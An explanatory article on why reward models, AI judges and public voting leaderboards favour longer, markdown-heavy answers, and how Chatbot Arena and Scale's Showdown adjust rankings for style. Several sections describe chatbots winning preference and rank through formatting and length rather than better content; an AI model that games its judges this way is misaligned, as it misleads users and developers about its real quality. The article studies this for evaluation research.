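# Formatting and Markdown Preferences of Reward Models, AI Judges and Human-Vote Leaderboards

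## Reward models, AI judges, voting arenas and markdown

Developers train and rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by having a judge pick the better of two answers to the same question. The judge is often a person, either a paid worker or a visitor to a public voting site. Developers also use reward models, which learn from past choices to score any answer, and AI judges, which are general language models instructed to compare or grade answers. All three kinds of judge often prefer answers with bullet lists, headers and bold text, sometimes even when the content is the same or worse. Because developers train models towards the answers judges prefer, this preference also affects how chatbots write.

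The formatting comes from Markdown, a plain-text notation that the blogger John Gruber released in March 2004. Dash (2026) recalls in *How Markdown took over the world* that bloggers then had to learn some HTML, the language of web pages, just to make a word bold, and that a small mistake could break the design of a whole site. Gruber replaced the HTML tags with characters that people already used for emphasis in emails. A `#` at the start of a line makes a header, two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a list item. Software then renders the text, converting the symbols into visible formatting. Nearly all note-taking apps, messaging apps and code-sharing sites now support Markdown. Chatbots write it by default, and Coddy's *AI Talks Markdown (By Default)* points out that they often do so when the user wanted only a simple sentence.

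### One answer in three forms

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep cut basil fresh. The model might produce this string of characters:

```
Cut basil keeps best **like cut flowers**:

- **Trim** the ends of the stems.
- **Stand** the stems in a glass of water.
- **Leave** the glass on the counter, not in the fridge.
```

A chat window that renders Markdown displays it like this:

> Cut basil keeps best **like cut flowers**:
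>
> - **Trim** the ends of the stems.
> - **Stand** the stems in a glass of water.
> - **Leave** the glass on the counter, not in the fridge.

And the same advice in plain prose would be:

> Cut basil keeps best with the ends of its stems trimmed, in a glass of water on the counter rather than in the fridge.

People who vote on a leaderboard usually see rendered markdown, with bold type and white space around lists. Reward models and AI judges receive the raw text, including the asterisks, hyphens and line breaks that produce this formatting. The text is split into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

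Real answers can differ much more than this. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3, an openly released model, answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained only on example answers replied with four paragraphs of prose. The other version, which was then further trained on preferences, wrote two paragraphs of prose followed by thirteen list items, each with a bold label and some under bold headings for "Applications" and "Challenges". Lambert judges that the two replies contain similar information. The preference training added structure, formatting and length, even though its method was designed to control length.

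### Preference pairs and reward models

Such training uses preference pairs, each of which records one prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. A labeller typically marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only the direction of the preference, not its strength. Language models now supply many of the labels as well, though outsiders do not know the balance of human and machine labels behind the latest systems. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "chosen" answer is only better than the other answer in the pair. Both may be wrong, or both right. The label also doesn't record why the labeller chose that answer, so developers can't tell from it whether the labeller liked the argument or the bullets. Lambert lists formatting habits among the biases that can pass from such data into a finished model, and thinks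 they are easier to detect and reduce than biases such as flattery.

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. The model scores both answers in a pair. Training then adjusts it to shrink a quantity called the loss, which the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, writes as

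loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen answer brings the loss down to 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected one pushes it up to 2.13. Over many thousands of pairs the scores come to agree with the labels more and more often.

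This formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Any pattern in the text that helps separate chosen from rejected answers will lower the loss, and asterisks are among the easiest to detect, while checking whether a proof works is much harder.

A developer can use a trained reward model as a filter, having a language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers to a large set of prompts, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. (Some methods train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, as was done for Tülu 3 in Lambert's example.) The repetition matters because, as *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues, a model can change its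 format much more easily than it can improve its content. Adding bold text to every answer is easier than being right more often, so a reward model's slight preference for bold can lead to a chatbot that uses it heavily.

### AI judges

An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no special training. The RLHF Book reprints an influential one from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots. The prompt contains the user's question, two answers labeled A and B, and instructions to compare them as an impartial judge on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation, then choose A, B or a tie. With other prompts, the judge grades a single answer.

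The MT-Bench prompt includes instructions to avoid bias from the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but none about formatting. One of its criteria is "level of detail", a quality that a long bulleted answer displays well. Because AI judges are much cheaper than people, developers use their verdicts to label new preference pairs as well as to score benchmarks. Any preferences the judge has then enter the next model's training.

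### Battles and ratings

The best-known public voting site began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and reported more than 5 million monthly users when it shortened its name to Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the official rankings.

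Anonymity keeps famous brands from swaying votes, but visitors still see each answer's layout, and they follow no common grading rubric. The votes are also used outside the leaderboard. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. Zhang and colleagues treat a public release of arena votes as another set of preference pairs.

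To turn battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and predicts results from differences in strength:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B)

A leaderboard estimates each model's strength by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The order of the battles doesn't matter because the method assumes that the models don't change. A reward model's loss uses the same formula, but with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each model.

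Leaderboards then convert strengths into points on a scale taken from Elo, the chess rating system. LMSYS's launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), adopted this scale along with Elo's base-10 curve. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Strengths in the formula above are in units of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so the same lead is ln 10, or about 2.30 units. One unit is therefore worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every rating to put the numbers in the range familiar from chess. The whole rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so Arena rightly calls it cosmetic.

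In the example leaderboard that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1,061. The gap of 63 points is 0.36 units of log-odds, and sigmoid(0.36) is 0.59, so the first model should beat the tenth in about 59 battles out of 100, a smaller margin than their ranks suggest. If voters had a slight preference for formatting, enough to turn an even contest into a 53–47 one, the favored model would gain about 21 points, which would have lifted the tenth model to fourth.

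The plain Bradley-Terry model cannot detect such a habit. It has one number per model, and everything that wins votes goes into that number, which is why LMSYS in 2024 added style control, an estimate of the separate effects of length and Markdown, in *Does style matter?*

### Why a judge might prefer the formatted answer

In the basil example, a voter who picks the bulleted version over the prose may have found it easier to use. Robbins's *For the love of God, learn to paragraph* describes headings, bullets and paragraph breaks as signals that a reader short of time and attention uses to work out the writer's plan, such as where one unit ends, what matters most and what is only support. On this account, formatting is part of an answer's quality, and a judge is right to reward it.

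The voter may instead have been using the layout to guess at the quality of the content. If careful answers have tended to come with headers and lists, then layout is evidence of care, which is useful when the content is hard to check. The guess is reasonable until that association ends, as it does once developers have trained weak models to format as heavily as strong ones.

A voter may also choose the bulleted version just because it looks tidy and professional, without understanding the answer any better or inferring anything from the formatting. This is the only case in which "bias" is clearly the right word.

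These explanations can all be true at once, and the mix probably varies by task, since numbered steps help more in software installation instructions than in a condolence letter. But they lead to different predictions. If formatting makes text easier to read, readers should find or remember more in the formatted version, not just like it more. If judges treat layout as a sign of care, their preference should weaken when they can check the content themselves, and it should mislead them when the worse answer has the better layout. If judges simply prefer how formatting looks, it should not improve their understanding, and the preference should persist even when they know that two versions have identical content. Reward models complicate matters because they don't see rendered text. Ease of reading can affect them only indirectly, through the choices of people who did see it, and from those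 choices they learn to associate formatting symbols with approval, whatever people's reasons were.

A vote alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it combines clarity, accuracy, tone, appearance and everything else into one choice. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes this loss of information as one of the basic weaknesses of preference data.

Length makes the problem worse. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, since they have more points to list and very short answers rarely have headers. Judges also prefer longer answers. In the roughly 50,000 arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In a larger set judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. The preferred answers also had more bold text and more lists, but these figures alone don't show whether the judges wanted bullets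 or wanted more material and got bullets along with it. The apparent preference for lists does seem to be partly a preference for length, since the estimated effect of lists in LMSYS's 2024 analysis fell by more than two thirds once the analysis also accounted for length.

A cleaner way to isolate layout is to take a formatted answer, strip out the formatting, and have the judge choose between the two versions. The format win rate is the share of choices that go to the formatted version, and 50% means no preference. Researchers can easily do this with reward models and AI judges, but arena votes compare whatever answers the models wrote, so researchers can only adjust those votes statistically. Length is hard to adjust for because it can be part of an answer's quality. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why answers lengthen under preference training, examined how far length is a meaningful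 feature and how far it is a spurious one. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem on which one model writes out its steps. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, so an adjustment that attributes the votes to length will deny the model credit for some of that improvement.

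## Chatbot Arena's 2024 adjustment for length and markdown

In August 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger Anthropic model, was sixteenth. The site had collected over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models by mid-2024, according to a conference presentation by Chiang and colleagues, so a shortage of votes was unlikely to explain these rankings. On August 28 LMSYS asked in a blog post why GPT-4o-mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low, "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". It answered that the ratings mixed the substance of answers with their style, and that adjusting for length and markdown could begin to separate the two.

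In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (the post's title on Arena's site), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe two imaginary models. Model A writes good code and accurate, unbiased answers, but is terse. Model B is less accurate and writes long, flowery answers in excellent markdown. If voters like both correctness and presentation, the two models can get the same rating.

### Adding style to the regression

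The leaderboard's ratings come from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is one row of data. The row has a 1 in the column for the model on the left of the screen, a −1 in the column for the model on the right, and zeros for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Fitting one strength per model to these rows gives the Bradley-Terry ratings. (LMSYS also reweights the battles, since some models appear more often than others.)

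Style control keeps all of this and adds a column for each style feature. LMSYS chose four features, which are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. "Lists" seems to mean list items, since LMSYS's own captions refer to a count of list elements. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the method to rate chatbots that AI agents had trained, counts items, so one list of thirteen bullets counts as thirteen. It also removes blocks of code before counting, because Python comments begin with `#`, as headers do, and would otherwise be counted as headers.

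The new columns don't hold the raw counts. For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 40 and 20. A reader would hardly notice the first difference, but in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. LMSYS contrasts this with the length adjustment in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, which divides the raw difference by its standard deviation and then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so both pairs get the same value.

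The two answers about basil in the previous section show how the formula handles markdown. The bulleted version has three list items and four bold phrases, and the prose version has neither, so the relative difference is 1 for lists and 1 for bold. Neither answer has a header, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and Huang and colleagues use 0 in such cases. For length, 31 words against 24 gives 7/55, or about 0.13, though the leaderboard would count tokens. A relative difference can't exceed 1, so three bullets against none get the same value as thirty against none, and one bold word against none gets the maximum value for bold. This is a crude measure of how formatted an answer looks, but it is workable over a very large number of battles.

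LMSYS then applies a "normalize" step, which its post does not define. Huang and colleagues standardize each relative difference over all battles, and *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes the 2024 method as doing the same. One unit of a style feature is therefore one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers on the site. LMSYS did not list the standard deviations, but if the one for length were 0.3, for example, a one-unit difference would mean that one answer was nearly twice as long as the other.

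The regression finally estimates the model strengths and the four style coefficients together:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + a × length gap + b × list gap + c × header gap + d × bold gap)

where each gap is a standardized relative difference and a, b, c and d are the style coefficients. When the two answers have the same style, every gap is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. That is why *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) can present the adjusted ratings as an answer to the question of what voters would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

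The regression can separate a model's strength from its style only because a model's style varies from answer to answer. Suppose GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus are compared in a thousand battles. GPT-4o-mini's answer is usually longer, but the gap varies, and sometimes Opus's is longer. If GPT-4o-mini wins more often when its answer is longer by an unusually large margin, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. It then applies the same coefficient to GPT-4o-mini's usual margin and lowers the model's estimated strength accordingly. This assumes that voters respond to a model's usual length the same way they respond to its occasional long answers, which may not be true.

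The style coefficients change a lot when they are estimated together with model strengths. Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar regression to about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, the French government's public arena. An extra standard deviation of bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when they left out model strengths, and 11% higher odds when they included them. Much of bold's apparent advantage arose because the models people prefer also tend to use more of it.

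### The size of the style coefficients

LMSYS ran the regression three times on the same votes, once with length and three markdown features, once with the markdown features alone and once with length alone.

| Style feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |
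| Three markdown features added up | 0.074 | 0.211 | – |

These coefficients are in log-odds, so they convert to win percentages and rating points in the same way as model strengths. If two equally strong models give answers with the same markdown, but one answer is one unit longer, the longer answer wins with probability sigmoid(0.249), or 56%, equivalent to a 43-point rating lead. If the answers are the same length, but one is a unit ahead on each of lists, headers and bold, it wins 52% of the time, equivalent to a 13-point lead. LMSYS called length the dominant style factor and the markdown effects "second order", which fits these figures.

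Without length in the regression, the same lead in markdown has a much larger estimated effect. The three markdown coefficients add up to 0.211, which means a 55% chance of winning, or 37 points. That is 24 points more than the estimate from the same votes with length included. The difference is due to length. Longer responses tend to have more bullets and bold text, so the markdown-only regression attributes those 24 points to markdown.

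The table allows a rough estimate of how much length increases with markdown. When the regression leaves out length, the markdown coefficients rise by approximately the length coefficient times the increase in length that accompanies the markdown. Their sum rises from 0.074 to 0.211, a difference of 0.137, and the length coefficient is 0.249. Dividing 0.137 by 0.249 gives 0.55, so an answer one unit ahead on all three markdown features was probably about half a unit ahead in length as well.

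Leaving out markdown changes the length coefficient much less, raising it only from 0.249 to 0.267. The overlap is the same, but markdown has little effect for the length coefficient to absorb. Adding length reduces the coefficient for lists by the largest share, 72%, and the one for headers by the smallest, 45%. This makes sense because each bullet adds a line of text, while a header adds only a few words.

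Neither total measures the effect of adding markdown to a finished answer. The 0.211 is too high because it includes much of the effect of length. The 0.074 is closer, since adding a few asterisks and hyphens barely changes an answer's length, but it still comes from comparing answers with different content.

Zilinskas and colleagues found the same overlap in the French votes. Headers went with 22% higher odds of winning per standard deviation when tested alone, but 9% when the regression also included bold, lists, emoji and code blocks. Adding length shrank the formatting coefficients again, and length had the largest coefficient, as in 2024. When the researchers then added measures of vocabulary and readability, some of which also overlap with length, the length effect fell to 8%, below the 11% for bold, and the effect of lists was no longer distinguishable from zero. These percentages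 aren't comparable with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardize the raw difference between answers rather than the relative one. Length may well have had the largest coefficient in 2024 partly because the regression included nothing else that varies with it, such as completeness or detail.

Length also had a larger effect than markdown in two other studies. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* measured markdown by its density rather than its amount, and found its effects secondary to those of length. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained to predict preferences, reports that controlling for markdown alone changed its results less than controlling for length alone.

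The exact coefficients depend on the models and voters involved. Huang and colleagues' standardized features are on the same scale as LMSYS's, but their coefficients were quite different. In their first round, with 795 votes, the coefficients were 0.294 for list items, 0.223 for bold and 0.169 for length. In the second round, with 1,096 votes on retrained models, length rose to 0.394 and bold fell to −0.007. These samples are small, with wide margins of error, and some of the models gave unusually short answers. Still, a list coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 is far from LMSYS's 0.031, and it would be a mistake to treat the 2024 figures as fixed measures of human preference.

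Voters also see gaps much larger than one unit. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 57% of decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These percentages overstate the effect of length because they include differences in quality between the models, but they show that length can matter much more when one answer is far longer than the other than it does in a typical battle.

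Even a one-unit difference in each style feature can outweigh a small lead in quality. Suppose model A is stronger than model B by 0.10, or about 17 points, but B's answers are one unit higher on all four features. The four coefficients sum to 0.323, so A wins sigmoid(0.10 − 0.323), or 44%, of battles. The ordinary leaderboard would put B 39 points ahead, while the style-controlled one would put A 17 points ahead.

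### Changes in rank

LMSYS published rankings for each version of the adjustment, for all battles and for a category of harder prompts. The table shows some of the models that changed rank the most and a few others whose changes are informative.

| Model | All prompts, unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, unadjusted | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
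| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Several models share a rank because of how the leaderboard handles uncertainty. According to LLM Arena, a Russian site with leaderboard code adapted from Chatbot Arena's, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. A model is statistically better than another if the bottom of its 95% confidence interval is above the top of the other's. Five models in LMSYS's table shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards they ranged from fourth, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to eighteenth, for Grok-2-mini, a small model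 from xAI.

Under this rule, a few points can move a model past several others when ratings are close, but a large change may not affect its rank when the gaps are wide. In Huang and colleagues' first round, style control raised the rating of one model with very short answers by 91 points, and it still came last. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, rose "substantially" along with the two Claude models, but its overall rank with both adjustments stayed at sixth. Its rank rose only in the markdown-only column and, by one place, on hard prompts.

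The separate columns help show each model's style. Grok-2-mini fell to fifteenth with either adjustment alone, so it probably gained from both long answers and heavy markdown. The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, fell three when it adjusted for markdown alone, and kept its original rank with both adjustments. The most likely explanation is that its answers were shorter than its rivals' but more heavily formatted. An August version of GPT-4o had the same pattern on a smaller scale.

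A small coefficient can still matter to a particular model, as it did for Claude 3 Opus. Adjusting for length alone moved Opus up only two places, to fourteenth, while adjusting for markdown alone moved it up eight. The markdown-only figure partly reflects length, as the coefficients do, but Opus also ranked four places higher with both adjustments than with length alone. Each style coefficient gives the effect of one unit, and a model that rarely uses lists or bold can be more than one unit behind its rivals in many battles. In the French data, the correlation between how much formatting a model used and how much its rating changed was −0.98, so the adjustment lowered models almost exactly in line with their use of formatting.

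On hard prompts, the adjusted rankings were closer to what critics of the original ranking had expected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first with the latest version of ChatGPT's model and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh whether LMSYS adjusted for length, markdown or both. GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to seventh with either adjustment alone, and to eleventh with both.

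The adjustment partly answers LMSYS's two questions. GPT-4o-mini owed some of its position to votes that tended to go to longer, more formatted answers, and the Claude models ranked lower for writing more plainly. But even after adjusting for both length and markdown, GPT-4o-mini was only one place below Claude 3 Opus over all prompts, so style did not fully explain its position to anyone who thought it was clearly the weaker model.

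### Observational data and the promised trials

LMSYS said its analysis was observational. It had not randomly assigned long or formatted answers to voters, so anything that affects both style and quality could distort the coefficients. LMSYS gave written-out reasoning as an example, and refusals could be another. A model that declines to answer usually does so in a sentence or two of plain text, and a voter who picks the other response may have done so only because it answered the question. In the regression, that vote would count as evidence that voters prefer length. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature it could add, but the 2024 version did not include them.

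The regression also uses the same coefficient for each feature in every kind of conversation. In the French votes, code blocks seemed to have almost no effect overall. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the battles by task, using rough keyword rules, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in coding requests and 6% lower odds in writing requests. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds in single-turn conversations and 7% higher odds in longer ones. An average coefficient would adjust too little in some of these battles and too much in others. But the researchers found no good evidence that formatting features interact, for instance that bold matters more under a header, so adding the effects together, as LMSYS did, seems reasonable.

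A randomized trial could deal with the larger problem. The site could strip the markdown from an answer for randomly chosen voters and check whether it wins less often with them than with other voters. Length is harder to test this way because it is difficult to lengthen an answer without changing its content. In the 2024 post, LMSYS said it was looking forward to "running prospective randomized trials" of length, markdown and other features.

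More than two years later, neither LMSYS nor the company that grew out of it appears to have published such an experiment. When Arena extended the method in 2025 to the emotional tone of answers, it noted that its analysis "remains observational". In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended that arenas run the experiment, because without it one cannot tell from the votes whether style control removes a bias or a real part of quality. Arena still uses style control in its rankings and has revised the method since 2024.

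## Scale AI's Showdown and what voters respond to

The votes behind the 2024 adjustment came from anonymous visitors, so LMSYS could estimate how much they favored long answers but didn't know who they were. In September 2025, the data-labeling company Scale AI opened a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, with voters it could describe. They are contributors to Outlier, the platform where Scale recruits people to write and grade training data. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) argues that the popular leaderboards depend on hobbyists and combine everyone's votes into one score.

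### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Outlier contributors get free use of leading models through a chat app called Playground. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes Gu, a product manager at Scale, as saying that participation is voluntary and unpaid.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how users vote. The app, which renders markdown, occasionally offers a comparison while someone is chatting with a model, and the user can decline before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, two answers to the latest message appear side by side as the models write them. One comes from the model the user was already talking to and the other from a rival, but the app hides which is which. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names, suggests switching to the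 winning model and continues the conversation from the winning answer.

Showdown voters have more reason to care about their choice than voters on a site built for testing models, because they wanted an answer to their question and the one they choose becomes part of their own conversation. But they have already been reading responses from one of the two models, so Scale adds a term to its regression for any advantage or disadvantage from familiarity.

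Scale verifies its users and allows each person one account. The users' median age is 31. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. According to the report, 88.6% have a college degree, but that figure includes the 32% of users in a "college" group, which an appendix defines as people currently enrolled. If that definition is right, only 56.6% have finished a degree.

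About 60% of voters took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total, so no small group of enthusiasts dominates the ranking. Their prompts are mostly everyday questions, chat and requests for text, with coding at 12.4% and reasoning problems at 4.0%. However, the voters aren't a sample of the general public. Many of them presumably grade AI answers for pay on other Outlier projects, which could make them either more careful or more likely to prefer the kind of answer that grading guidelines reward.

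### Length, markdown and loading time

An answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters could also declare a tie. If it makes no difference which side of the screen an answer is on, ties account for the remaining 13%, and the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner. This is an extreme gap in length, and the percentages again reflect differences in quality between the models as well as length.

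Scale adjusts for style with the same kind of regression as LMSYS, but its features are the differences in token count and loading time, and a single count of all the markdown elements in each answer. One coefficient covers headers, lists and bold together, so the result can't show which of them voters like. Scale also describes absolute differences, where LMSYS uses relative ones, so a lead of thirty bullets counts for ten times as much as a lead of three.

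Scale AI reports that voters preferred longer answers, more markdown and, less predictably, slower loading, but it doesn't give the coefficients. It suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Length is one possible explanation. Longer answers take longer to generate, so loading time may reflect part of the length effect that the token count misses.

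A later study of Compar:IA, the French arena, makes it doubtful that voters prefer slower answers. In March 2026 the site began reusing stored answers to repeated questions to save money. Visitors were randomly shown either a fresh answer as the model wrote it or a stored one, which usually filled the screen in under a second. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when voters watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. But among answers that visitors watched being written, slower ones had no detectable advantage. The estimated effect of doubling the wait was between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. Voters seem to penalize text that appears instantly rather than reward delay, and Showdown streams both of its answers, so that penalty probably doesn't apply there.

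### o3 and o4-mini without markdown

Showdown also tested markdown by accident. Scale took each model's answers straight from its API, the connection through which other software uses a model, without asking for a particular format. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* explains that, starting with a December 2024 version of o1, the company's reasoning models avoid markdown in the API unless the first line of the developer's message contains "Formatting re-enabled". A developer in the forum thread *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* reported that this did not work with o4-mini, so it may not have been reliable.

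The two models therefore wrote in plain text because of a default setting for software developers, not because that format suited the question. Showdown showed their answers next to rivals' answers that had headers and bullets, and both models ranked low. The table gives the ranks of some of the 13 models before and after each adjustment.

| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
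|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, tied with four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised o4-mini's score, but not enough to change its rank. This is what one would expect if voters had been penalizing both models for missing formatting.

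With all three adjustments, however, o3 was ninth again. Adjusting for loading time or length alone lowered its rank, so those adjustments offset the gain from adjusting for markdown. The markdown-only adjustment may also have placed o3 too high. If leaving out length inflated the markdown coefficient, as it did in 2024, the adjustment would overcompensate a model that uses little markdown.

In later data, style control improved both models' ranks. Scale AI's post about its November 20, 2025 leaderboard update, *SEAL Showdown*, lists 22 entries with and without the full adjustment. Style control raised o3 from 17th to 11th and o4-mini from 20th to 17th. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting raised o4-mini from 76th to 63rd of 116 models.

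The test is still rough, because a model that organizes an answer as a list but leaves out the markdown symbols may make it harder to read than ordinary prose. A low rank for text without markdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters dislike well-written paragraphs. A better test would compare o3's formatted answers with its unformatted ones and check whether the formatted ones won more often on similar prompts. Scale called the missing markdown a potential confounder and said it planned further analysis.

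Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when Scale adjusted for length but stayed first when Scale adjusted for markdown. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell five places with the length adjustment and rose two with the markdown adjustment. In the November list, the full adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to 12th. Among models that all use markdown, length affected rank more than markdown did. Markdown had the largest effect on a model that often left it out.

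Missing markdown may also have hurt GPT-5, whose low rank surprised Scale. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *FYI*, quotes the company's GPT-5 guide as saying that the model does not format its final answers in markdown by default when developers use it through the API. Scale's post doesn't mention this. To test whether Showdown's setting was to blame, Scale had annotators write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models, and GPT-5 still lost most of those battles. It won between 25% and 35% against the Claude and Gemini models and GPT-4.1, but 45% against o3 and 53% against o4-mini. These results fit a penalty for plain text, which would cancel out between models that share the same default, but they fit equally well with GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini being less popular. Each percentage also comes from fewer than 90 battles.

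GPT-5's rankings are also evidence against the idea that voters like slow answers. More reasoning normally means a longer wait, but with style control, GPT-5 ranked 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high.

### Differences between voters and between tasks

An average preference for formatting could hide the fact that some people like bullets and others dislike them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for individual differences in which models people prefer, using 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The researchers ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They concluded that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

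That conclusion is too strong for the data. Users had an average of 59 different prompts each, spread over 20 models, or about six battles per model. With so few votes, their rankings would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also give different results for the same votes. The researchers attribute the higher Elo figure to smoothing towards the aggregate, but each user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the overall ranking. The 0.43 is probably better evidence of shared taste than the 0.04 is of its absence. One could separate taste from noise by checking whether a ranking from half of a user's votes predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

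The study also analyzed the topics and writing style of users' prompts, not the formatting of the answers they chose, so its results can't show how many voters like markdown.

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed people who judged the same pair of unchanged models at least a month apart. Their chance of voting "both are bad" rose by about 2.3 percentage points a month. Voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start, so they had become harder to please but no worse at telling models apart. This result doesn't show whether their liking for bullets has also changed now that nearly every chatbot uses them.

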